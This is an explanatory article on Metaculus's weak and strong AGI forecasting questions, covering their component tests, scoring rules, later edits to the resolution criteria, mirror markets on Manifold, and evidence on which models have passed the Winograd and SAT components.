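# Bundles of tests as resolution criteria for AGI forecasting questions

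## What a bundled AGI question asks and how it is settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can handle the wide range of mental tasks that people can, whereas most earlier systems did one thing well. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what would count as AGI, which makes its arrival hard to forecast. Some forecasting questions therefore use a handful of tests, such as a conversation test, an exam, a video game and the assembly of a model car. For the question's purposes, AGI has arrived once a single AI system can pass every test. Such a list of tests is a bundle, and each test, together with its pass mark, is a component.

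The two best-known bundles are on the forecasting site Metaculus. Question 3479 ("the weak question") opened in January 2020 and is about the first "weakly general" AI system. Question 5121 ("the strong question") opened in August 2020 and is about the first "general" one.

### How a forecasting platform works

Metaculus publishes questions about future events and collects probabilities from anyone who signs up. Forecasters state their probabilities directly and the site combines them, whereas in a prediction market people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Some questions have a yes-or-no answer. A question that begins with "when" has a date as its answer, and forecasters respond with a distribution, which is a curve that spreads 100% of probability over the possible dates and is higher where the event seems more likely. Part of the curve can lie beyond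 the end of the scale. In August 2025, for example, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) together put 2.3% on a date after 2200.

The site merges these curves into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. People usually quote the community median, the date by which forecasters collectively give a 50% chance that the question will have resolved. In late October 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the weak question, with a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and another quarter after 1 November 2029.

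The first of those quartiles was already in the past. This can be reasonable because a date question resolves to the day the event happened, even if the decision that it happened comes much later. Some forecasters may believe that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has checked yet. Others may not have updated an old forecast.

Once a question resolves, Metaculus scores the forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which its *Scores FAQ* explains. On a yes-or-no question, the basic score is ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, and everyone else gets a negative score, which falls without limit as p approaches zero.

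The scoring rule uses a logarithm so that forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, the probability that a fair die will land on six is about 17%. If the site simply scored forecasters by the probability they had placed on the actual outcome, a forecaster who answered 5% would average 0.80 and one who answered honestly only 0.72. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecaster scores higher, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the one who answered 5%.

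For a date question the score becomes ln f(x), where f is the forecaster's curve and x is the date the event occurred. A curve with a sharp peak at the right date scores very well, one with the same peak at the wrong date scores badly, and one spread over a century scores somewhere in between. Metaculus then rescales the result against either a flat curve (the baseline score) or everybody else's forecasts (the peer score).

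Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. This can greatly reduce scores on very long questions. The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. If it resolved at its 2027 median and the rule applied as written, fewer than eight of its 180 years would carry a score. The best possible baseline score on a date question would fall from 183 points to about 8, so points are probably not what draws people to this question.

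A resolver, who may be a single person, a committee or the platform's staff, decides whether the event has happened. The resolver applies the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for how and when the question settles. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept, by taking part, as the basis for their scores. If the criteria conflict with the background section above them, the resolver follows the criteria.

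Metaculus administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, for instance because reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, often because it rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. In both cases, forecasting stops and Metaculus scores nobody. This could happen to a bundled question, since one of the required tests may never take place in the form the question's author intended.

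### Why AGI needs a checkable stand-in

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within days the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was already here. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also declared that month that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an assessment by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and noted that no generally accepted test exists.

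Specialists also disagree sharply about what counts as AGI. The science writer Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less text. A forecaster asked for "the date of AGI" could therefore reasonably name a year in the past or one decades away, and no later event would prove either answer wrong.

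*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, discusses a case of this kind. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined AGI before forecasting it. On LEAP's definition, AI must outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. The two forecasts may well concern different events, so the 23-year gap between them does not show a disagreement about the speed of progress.

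Even under LEAP's definition, a resolver would have to list the non-physical tasks, find the experts and run the comparison. An alternative is to let a panel decide. 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, recounts how Microsoft and OpenAI tried this in their partnership contract. Under terms of October 2025, independent experts would have had to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and their confirmation would have ended the revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies dropped that trigger and let the payments run until 2030. A forecasting question cannot replace AGI with a calendar date as the contract did, because the date of AGI is what forecasters are asked to predict.

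Named tests with numerical pass marks are another option, and they fit the general advice in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The guidelines recommend a check that they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. The check is whether a genuine clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether the question's criteria had come true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is one example that is hard to settle this way, because nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. "When will AGI arrive?" has the same problem. "When will an AI system score 90% on this set of questions?" is much easier to settle.

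Metaculus suggests writing several separate questions when a theme is too vague to pass the check. For example, it would split the decline of the United States as a world power into questions about GDP rankings, the dollar's reserve status and public debt. The AGI questions instead join several checkable propositions with "and" in a single question.

The case for bundling tests is that a specialist program might pass any single one. Programs beat the best human players at chess and then at Go, and Musser writes that each time the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. A program that converses, uses common sense to work out what pronouns refer to, solves exam mathematics problems and explores a video game is harder to dismiss as a specialist. The tests therefore need to be unlike one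 another, and one system has to pass them all. People dispute whether such a system would be general in any deeper sense.

Joining the components with "and" also makes the rule strict. A system that passes three components out of four gets no partial credit, and the question stays open. By contrast, when the *State of AI Report* graded its ten predictions from the previous year, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose a looser rule for a set of tests. They proposed ten tasks and would take success on any eight as strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society.

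### The two questions and their pass marks

The weak question was meant to get forecasters to narrow a very wide range of expert opinion. Metaculus published the original, and its text also circulates as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The background section cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. The author chose tests that a typical college-educated person could complete easily. The strong question uses harder tests that at least some humans can complete.

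| Question | Component | What the system must do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | Pass for a human in conversation | Reliable success in a test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize |
| Weak | Winograd-style test | Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 90%, on a set where humans also reach at least 90% |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Answer the full mathematics section from images of the exam pages | 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) |
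| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn the Atari game from the screen and the standard controls | All 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play |
| Strong | Adversarial Turing test | Pass for a human over two hours of text, images and audio | One success in a well-designed test |
| Strong | Robotic assembly | Build a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people | One satisfactory demonstration |
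| Strong | Hendrycks question set (MMLU) | Answer questions from many fields of expertise | 90% mean accuracy across all subjects |
| Strong | APPS | Write programs that solve interview-level coding problems | 90% top-1 accuracy |

The pass marks for the strong question's first three components come from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which reproduces the March 2026 wording. The coding mark comes from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market mirror of the question. Authors and administrators have changed some details over the years, including by removing a limit on SAT papers in the training data and a 75% minimum in each MMLU subject.

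In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The strong question uses an adversarial version, in which judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and do their best to expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a long-running contest for conversation programs, and it offered a silver medal to any that could pass for human through text alone.

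A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which a reader needs common sense to tell what "it" refers to. The SAT is an American university entrance exam. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1980s game in which the player searches an underground maze for keys and treasure, with long stretches in which the player earns no points that could guide a learning program.

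MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled. APPS, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, is a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, the middle of which is called "interview". Top-1 accuracy counts only one answer to each problem, so a system may not make several attempts and submit the best.

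Both questions require a unified system rather than a collection of specialised parts. The system must be able, for instance, to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress through the game or the assembly. Either question can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. A majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can also resolve the strong question, but on the weak question such a vote only settles disputes.

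The question resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, whether in a paper, a talk or a press release. Metaculus would probably not accept these arrangements from a new author today. Under its guidelines, only its administrators can resolve questions, and a question should not take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle unless the subject is important enough to justify the effort.

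Neither question has resolved. The strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was still open in early December 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters and a median forecast of 15 April 2030. The weak question was open in the late-October listing, with about 1,800 forecasters.

People often quote both medians as dates for AGI itself. A July 2023 headline that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, described the weak question's four tests as "human-like AI". Longterm Wiki summarizes the strong question as a crowd forecast of when AGI will arrive and recommends it as a reference point for timelines. Such accounts tend to omit the component tests, so a reader who sees "April 2030" in an article may not know that the forecast depends on whether a robot can assemble a model Ferrari.

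## Choosing the tests and changing them later

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, opened the weak question on 18 January 2020. Its background section survives in a March 2023 copy under the name of Our World in Data. There Aguirre wrote that AI had begun to manage speech recognition, translation and even driving, but only through narrow systems that each did one job. The tests therefore had to be ones that a narrow system would fail. Aguirre did not explain why he chose these four. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who wrote the strong question later that year, gave no reasons in its criteria either. Readers can only infer what the tests were for from the conditions attached to them and from what AI could do at the time.

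### What the tests would have excluded in 2020

Several conditions in the weak question block shortcuts researchers already knew about. By 2020, language models could get around 90% on the original Winograd sentences, but many researchers suspected that they relied on which words tend to occur together. Aguirre therefore required a "robust version" of the test and gave as an example Winogrande, a much larger set from which its makers had filtered out many sentences that word associations alone could solve.

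The system had to read the SAT questions from images of the exam pages, so nobody could help it by typing out a problem or turning a diagram into equations. Aguirre also originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, presumably to exclude a system that had memorized past exams. Training on other mathematics problems was "fair game" if they were arguably distinct from SAT exams.

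The *Montezuma's Revenge* test limited the system to 100 hours of play. Researchers at the time commonly trained game-playing programs on 200 million frames per game, which is more than 900 hours, so the limit excluded programs that learned by sheer repetition. The system also had to use the picture on the screen and the standard controls, so it could not read the positions of keys and enemies directly from the game's memory.

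The conversation test had the loosest wording of the four. Aguirre referred to the Loebner silver prize, which no program had won, but did not specify how long the conversation would last or how many judges the system had to fool.

The SAT mark, the 75th percentile, fits poorly with Aguirre's aim of choosing tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy, since about three-quarters of test-takers score below it. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* is a post that lists definitions from many places, including both Metaculus bundles "almost word-for-word". It argues that a definition of general intelligence should include the vast majority of humans, and that almost every test on the list except Turing's would exclude them.

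The complaint applies even more to the strong question. Barnett required only that "at least some humans" can complete the tests, and these can be different people for each test. Few people, if any, could score 90% across law, medicine and physics and also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. A system that passed the strong bundle would be well beyond a typical person in this respect, even if it lacked other abilities that all typical people have.

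### From the weak question to the strong one

Readers objected early on that the weak question was about something much less than AGI. In October 2020, in the comments on Linch's (2020) post *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, Jacob Pfau asked how far to trust the "Metaculus median AGI timeline". Matthew van der Merwe replied by quoting the criteria in full, and pointed out that they were quite different from the usual meanings of AGI, human-level AI or transformative AI. (OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) He also doubted that all forecasters had read the detailed criteria. Linch agreed that the criteria differed greatly from what people in that community meant by AGI.

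Pfau agreed too, and mentioned helping with "Matt Barnett's new question", which was still open to feedback from readers. This was very probably the strong question. Its tests are harder and seem to reflect a change in the state of the art. In May 2020, between the two questions' opening dates, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text and could attempt many tasks without special training. After GPT-3, fluent text was weaker evidence of general ability than it had been in January.

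Each of Barnett's components required something GPT-3 could not do. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so it would have lost track of a two-hour conversation, and it could not handle images or sound. It answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly and solved almost none of the APPS problems. The robotic component excluded all software-only systems. Barnett specified that the robot would be given instructions a human could read, which made it harder to qualify with a factory robot programmed for one particular assembly.

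In that exchange, Pfau thought that without the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion the weak question "would be far from AGI". The strong question has no video game in it, so despite the names people have given the two bundles, the strong one does not include all the weak one's tests. A system could in principle pass all four strong components without ever learning an unfamiliar game from the screen in under 100 hours. The strong question could then resolve while the weak one stayed open, although forecasters evidently expect the opposite order.

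The date of the strong question is also unclear. Metaculus lists it as opening on 23 August 2020, but some of the present criteria must be newer. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, and the criteria mention a "circa-2021" Ferrari kit. Pfau's comment shows that Barnett was still collecting feedback in October 2020. Barnett may have created a draft on the listed date, or the question may have opened with other tests that Barnett later replaced. If the tests were replaced, forecasts from the first months were about a different bundle, and a chart of the median that starts in 2020 combines forecasts of two different events.

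### What changed in the wording

Dated copies of the two questions make it possible to narrow down when four later changes took place.

| Question | Change | Latest copy with the old wording | Earliest copy with the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "An artificial general intelligence" became "AI system" | October 2020, quoted under Linch's post | March 2023, Our World in Data |
| Weak | Limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data removed | March 2023, Our World in Data | Current text |
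| Strong | Minimum of 75% in every MMLU subject removed | Undated, Manifold | March 2026, Longterm Wiki |
| Strong | Link to the Ferrari assembly guides redirected to an archive | None | March 2026, Longterm Wiki |

None of these copies includes an explanation of the changes, so the reasons below are guesses. An explanation may exist in the comments, which numbered 650 on the strong question alone by March 2026.

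The first change affected only a label, not what a system has to do. In October 2020, the question defined a system that passed the four tests as "an artificial general intelligence", which is the claim van der Merwe and others disputed. By March 2023, the label was "AI system". Read literally, the new definition means that a program that cannot explore *Montezuma's Revenge* is not an AI system. The strong question has the same odd definition, and its web address still includes "date of artificial general intelligence", so Metaculus probably relabelled both questions. The new label made the headline describe the tests more accurately, which helps anyone who reads only the headline.

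Removing the ten-exam limit changed what a system has to do, but the limit was also very hard to check. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, and a model trained on text from across the web has probably seen many more than ten SAT papers. Under the old wording, a resolver would have had to disqualify nearly every large language model or accept the developer's word, which nobody outside the company could verify. This difficulty is a likely motive for the change, which came some time after March 2023.

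The 75% minimum in the strong question served a different purpose. It guarded against a bad result in a single subject, which an average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide. A system that averages 90.5% in 56 subjects and gets 62% in the last has a mean of 90%, so it passes under the current criteria even though it would have failed under the old ones. Unlike the SAT limit, this condition is easy to check, because a developer can publish the score for each subject. The best justification for dropping it is that MMLU's answer key contains errors. If enough of the official answers in a subject are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly could still score below 75%.

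The Ferrari link is the simplest case. It used to lead to the assembly guides on the website of De Agostini, a publisher of model kits. It now leads to the Internet Archive's copy of that page, saved on 9 January 2025, so somebody must have changed the link between then and mid-March 2026, probably because the original page had disappeared or seemed likely to. The component depends on instructions written for people, and without them a resolver would have trouble deciding what counted as an equivalent kit.

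### Whether to edit a question that people are forecasting

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract, which suggests a strong objection to editing them. The parties to a contract normally have to agree to an amendment, but nobody can get agreement from 1,800 forecasters, some of whom made one prediction years ago and never came back. Metaculus will still score their old forecasts against the edited criteria.

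If the criteria are edited after a forecast is made, a forecaster who was right about both the technology and the original rules can still score very poorly. Suppose that in 2022 someone expected a chatbot to pass all four weak tests in 2025, but also expected it to have trained on hundreds of SAT papers. That chatbot would not have qualified under the criteria at the time, so an honest forecaster would have put little probability on 2025. If a resolver applies the current criteria and finds that the chatbot qualifies, the question resolves to the date the system became public, which may be earlier than the edit, and the forecaster receives a very poor score for 2025.

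Editing also makes the history of the forecast harder to interpret. A bundled question resolves only when a system meets the last of its conditions, so removing a condition can make the date earlier or leave it unchanged, but cannot delay it. Both deletions in the table work in this direction. Faster progress in AI also moves the median earlier, and someone looking at a chart cannot tell the two causes apart. The median for the strong question was September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy and, according to Metaculus, April 2030 by early December. This drop of more than two years in nine months may well be a response to news about AI, but a reader can be confident of that only after checking that the criteria stayed the same over those months.

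The argument for editing starts from the question's original purpose, which for Aguirre was to narrow down when weakly general AI would arrive. If the ten-exam limit had stayed, the weak question might have remained open long after systems had far surpassed every other part of it, only because nobody could establish a fact about their training data. Forecasters would then have been predicting whether some developer would ever train a capable model on unusually clean data, or how a resolver would handle a lack of evidence, and few people would find either prediction useful. Metaculus might eventually have had to annul the question, leaving every forecaster without a score, including those who had followed the rules most carefully.

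The harm an edit does depends partly on how closely forecasters read the criteria. Van der Merwe thought it unclear how many had read the details, while Pfau suspected that most Metaculus users were used to noticing where a question's criteria depart from its intent. If many forecasters respond mainly to the headline, an edit that brings the criteria closer to it hardly changes what they thought they were predicting. If Pfau is right, the edit most harms careful readers, whose forecasts took the old wording into account. Neither had data, and Metaculus's published forecasts do not show which forecasters read the criteria.

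Replacing a dead link with an archived copy of the same page is clearly worthwhile, because it keeps the test as it was. Deleting the SAT limit is also fairly easy to defend, since nobody could apply it, although forecasters deserved a dated notice beside the criteria. Deleting the MMLU minimum is harder to defend, because Metaculus could have excluded the questions with faulty answers and kept the minimum, preserving the original demand for competence in every subject.

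Another option is to leave the old question unchanged and open a new one. Barnett did this in 2022. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* had named one of the definitions "Barnettian AGI". In a comment on it, Barnett wrote that the strong question's criteria were "out of date" and recommended a new question with a "more thorough, and clearer definition". The new question appears to be Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which opened on 19 July.

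Barnett's later question drops the robot, exam and coding problem and keeps only the conversation test, defined much more precisely. The conversation lasts at least two hours, and all the judges and human participants are experts on the weaknesses of current AI. The system passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. Both questions let Metaculus administrators judge whether a test was well designed, but the strong question sets no such threshold for passing. Barnett evidently came to think that one demanding test with exact rules defined AGI better than four tests with looser ones.

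The new question left the forecasts on the old one intact, but it drew fewer forecasters. One listing shows 175, compared with about 1,900 on the strong question, which is still the one people quote. In the same comment thread, a reader noted that a new definition of AGI adds to the number in use without replacing any of them. Another suggested a set of Metaculus questions that differ only in their definition of AGI. The same forecasters could then see how much their dates depend on the definition, and might notice inconsistencies in their own views. When a question is edited, the old and new wordings could similarly run side by side for a while. The difference between the two medians would be an estimate of how much the edit had moved the forecast.

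### Copies that no longer match

Editing a question on Metaculus does not update the copies other people have made. The clearest example is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market on Manifold. Its creator described it as a mirror of the strong question that "resolves according to the same criteria", and pasted in the full text, including the 75% minimum for every MMLU subject. Metaculus has since removed that minimum, so the pasted criteria no longer match the ones the market is supposed to mirror.

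The difference in wording would matter if a system scored 62% in one subject but had a mean of 90%. If it passed the other components too, Metaculus could resolve its question. On Manifold, some traders would point to the promise to follow Metaculus, while others would point to the criteria on the page, which the system had failed. The first group probably has the better argument, because the purpose of a mirror is to settle in the same way as the original. But "the same criteria" could mean the criteria as they stood when the creator copied them, and a trader who had bet on a late date because of the 75% minimum would have a reasonable grievance. Until someone corrects the copy, a gap between the two sites' forecasts might come from the difference in wording as well as any difference of opinion about AI.

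A market can avoid this conflict by relying on Metaculus' decision instead of repeating the criteria. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves when the strong question does, and the answer is "no" if the market's creator feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself, might still meet the criteria. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though very few people had taken part. Edits on Metaculus still affect this market, because each condition that Metaculus removes makes it easier for a rigid model to qualify, and traders who think the question is too weak become more likely to win.

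## Checking the Winograd and SAT tests

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met three of the weak question's four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. These two written tests are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to a model can give it the questions and count the right answers. Judged by the question's pass marks, Mollick was mostly right about GPT-4 but wrong about GPT-3.

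### What a Winograd schema tests

The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd test in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. Its name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis includes the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most people take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so people must be using what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

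A pair of sentences like this is a Winograd schema. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions a good schema must meet. Both nouns must be possible answers, which rules out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant. Common word pairings must also not give away the answer. In a sentence about a race car that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can guess correctly just because "race car" and "fast" often appear together.

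The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it is right only half the time. Common sense therefore seemed necessary to score far above 50%. The best of six programs in a 2016 contest got 58% on 60 pronoun problems. Three years later, a language model scored 90.1% on the original collection of 273 sentences.

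### How researchers built WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues built *WinoGrande* (2019), the larger test that the weak question gives as an example. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write pairs of sentences. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the workers from reusing the same few topics.

The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. The researchers kept the 53,000 that most checkers answered correctly, that had one clearly better answer, and that nobody could solve just from the words next to the pronoun.

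An algorithm called AfLite then removed questions with less obvious giveaways. The researchers trained a language model on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 classifiers on random samples of these lists and had each one guess the answers to questions outside its sample. The classifiers were too simple to reason about permits or protests, so if at least three-quarters of the guesses on a question were right, the question probably contained a statistical clue. The algorithm deleted up to 500 of the most guessable questions, then repeated the process until there were fewer than 500 to delete.

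In one deleted pair, a monkey loved some balls and ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve this by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. The final set has 12,282 questions, including a public validation set of 1,267 and a test set of 1,767 whose answers are secret.

People scored 94.0% on the WinoGrande test set, which satisfies the weak question's condition that humans reach at least 90%, but that score is based on the majority vote of three workers on each question. If their mistakes were independent, workers who were each right only 85% of the time would reach 94% by majority vote. They probably tended to miss the same badly written sentences, so one person's score is likely to be between 85% and 94%. A resolver would almost certainly accept WinoGrande anyway, since the criteria mention it by name.

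### Which models have reached 90%

Researchers fine-tuned some of the models with published scores, which means they trained them further on thousands of WinoGrande questions. General models had at most a few worked examples in the prompt. The scores below come from the WinoGrande paper, the survey by Kocijan and colleagues, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

| Model | Year | Type | WinoGrande score | Source |
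|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 79.1% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | General | 77.7% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| A version of T5 | 2020 | Fine-tuned | 89.4% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Fine-tuned | 91.3% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| PaLM | 2022 | General | 85.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | General | 87.5% | OpenAI |

UNICORN was the first of these models to pass 90%, but it was specialized for common-sense questions and could not have met the bundle's other requirements. GPT-3 scored more than 12 points below 90%. It also fell short on the older, easier collection, with 88.3%, so Mollick's claim about GPT-3 is wrong on either version. GPT-4 came close to 90% in OpenAI's test but did not reach it.

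A resolver may not find a score for a current model. WinoGrande was among the seven standard benchmarks in OpenAI's 2023 table, but leading laboratories now mostly report results on long programming tasks, office work and advanced mathematics. Unless the developers vouch for their system, the resolver would have to run the test.

The Winograd test is cheap to run. Its public validation set has 1,267 questions, so a system needs 1,141 right answers to reach 90%. Chance would usually move the score of a system with a true accuracy of 90% by no more than about 1.7 percentage points.

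The choice of method can matter much more. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's reported score of 83.7% for its open model Gemma 2 27B, but the paper's own test of the model gave 66%. That test put each option into the sentence and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed, instead of asking the model for an answer. A resolver should therefore publish the exact prompt and scoring method along with the result.

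Some of the questions are also faulty. Gevers and colleagues found 82 in the validation set that broke the rules for a Winograd schema or had grammatical errors, and one of their annotators doubted another 22. A system that got all 104 wrong could still score 91.8%, so the faults don't prevent a system from reaching the pass mark.

### The SAT mark and the page images

SAT mathematics scores run from 200 to 800. The criteria give 600 as the 75th percentile for 2016, but only as an example. The exam can date from about 2015 to 2020, so a resolver who used a 2019 exam would need the 2019 percentiles.

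Matching the year is sensible because the exam's difficulty can change. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) reports that GPT-4 answered a larger share of questions correctly on later exams, and concludes that the mathematics section had become easier. Students in later years took the easier exam too, so comparing a system with them largely corrects for the change.

GPT-4 appears to be the first model with a published score that met the threshold. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that it scored 700, at about the 89th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had narrowly missed the threshold with 590, at about the 70th percentile.

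The weak question requires images of the SAT pages, but OpenAI gave GPT-4 the exam questions as text and added a picture only where a question included one. A version of GPT-4 that could not see the pictures still scored 690, so the diagrams made little difference to the result. This doesn't show that GPT-4 could have read whole pages.

That was a real doubt in 2023. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) tested a later version of GPT-4 on Brazil's national entrance exam for that year. In mathematics it scored 55% without the images, 66% with them, and 75% when written captions replaced them. The model evidently got more from a description of a diagram than from the diagram itself.

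Newer models can still have trouble with pictures. *GSM8K-V* (2025) presents grade-school word problems as drawn scenes, so the solver has to find the quantities in the pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 59% on the drawn versions and 96% on the text versions, while people got 91% on the drawn versions. An SAT page is much easier to read because it prints most of the problem in words, but the gap is still a good reason to test a system on actual page images.

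*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's next main model, answered 47 of 54 mathematics questions correctly on an SAT practice test. The test used the newer digital SAT's two-part format, so it falls outside the years in the criteria, and the paper gives the percentage of correct answers but no percentile. A resolver could check this by photographing an old exam paper, giving the pictures to a current model and looking up its score in that year's tables.

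The SAT result is hardly in doubt, because AI systems have solved math problems much harder than any on the SAT. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle.

### Passing in an unexpected way

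Levesque and the other designers of the Winograd test expected that a successful program would have a store of everyday knowledge and some way to reason with it. Researchers tried to build such programs. Kocijan and colleagues describe one from 2019 that solved 84% of the original sentences when people prepared the sentences and the relevant knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software did the preparation.

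The programs that succeeded were language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Nobody gave them rules about councils and permits. GPT-4's ability on the SAT and other exams also came almost entirely from this initial training on text. OpenAI did no special training for the exams, and GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was about the same before its training from human feedback (73.7%) as after it (74.0%). Developers have since trained models specifically to work through mathematics step by step, so the systems that won Olympiad medals owe less of their ability to the initial training.

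This affects how much a pass means but not whether a system passes, because the criteria set a score and allow any method. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Ernest Davis, the writer of most of the original sentences, conclude that their own test failed at its main purpose. It was easy for people to take and easy to mark, but it did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to do the same.

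They were also unimpressed by WinoGrande. More than half the questions in the filtered set no longer have their paired twin, so a crude rule can get more than half of them right. One question gives away its answer by saying that a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square". They note that UNICORN scored above 90% on WinoGrande despite little progress in common-sense reasoning.

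Their argument that a high score does not prove common sense is convincing, especially since they had every reason to defend the test. Their evidence that language models lack common sense is much weaker today, because it came largely from GPT-3 and other models of that period. Current models might have a good deal of common sense, but a WinoGrande score would be poor evidence either way.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

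A more practical objection is contamination. If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model may simply remember the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) suggests that GPT-4's exam results may come from such a "cramming strategy", and points to much worse results on other exams. For example, GPT-4 solved only about 20% of the mathematics problems from the advanced entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. But those problems are much harder than the SAT's, so one would expect a low score with or without cramming.

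OpenAI had checked for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each exam question and searching for them in the training data. It removed any question with a match, recalculated the score and reported the lower of the two results. Removing these questions made very little difference overall. But the search could miss a question that appeared online in slightly different words, and OpenAI did not check the data it used for training from human feedback.

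In mathematics, the best reply to the objection is that models now solve new and much harder problems. The organizers of the 2025 Olympiad chose problems that contestants had not seen before, and a model cannot have memorized the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved. A system that can do this kind of mathematics does not need to have memorized the answers to an SAT paper.

The weak question requires an SAT exam from 2015 to 2020, which makes it almost impossible to be sure the model hasn't seen the paper. Those exams are all at least six years old now, and many are online with worked solutions. A new exam would be a fairer test, but the criteria don't allow one. Metaculus removed the limit on SAT papers in the training data, so a resolver can accept a result on an old paper even if the model has seen it. Also testing the model on a recent exam would show whether memorization had affected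 its score.

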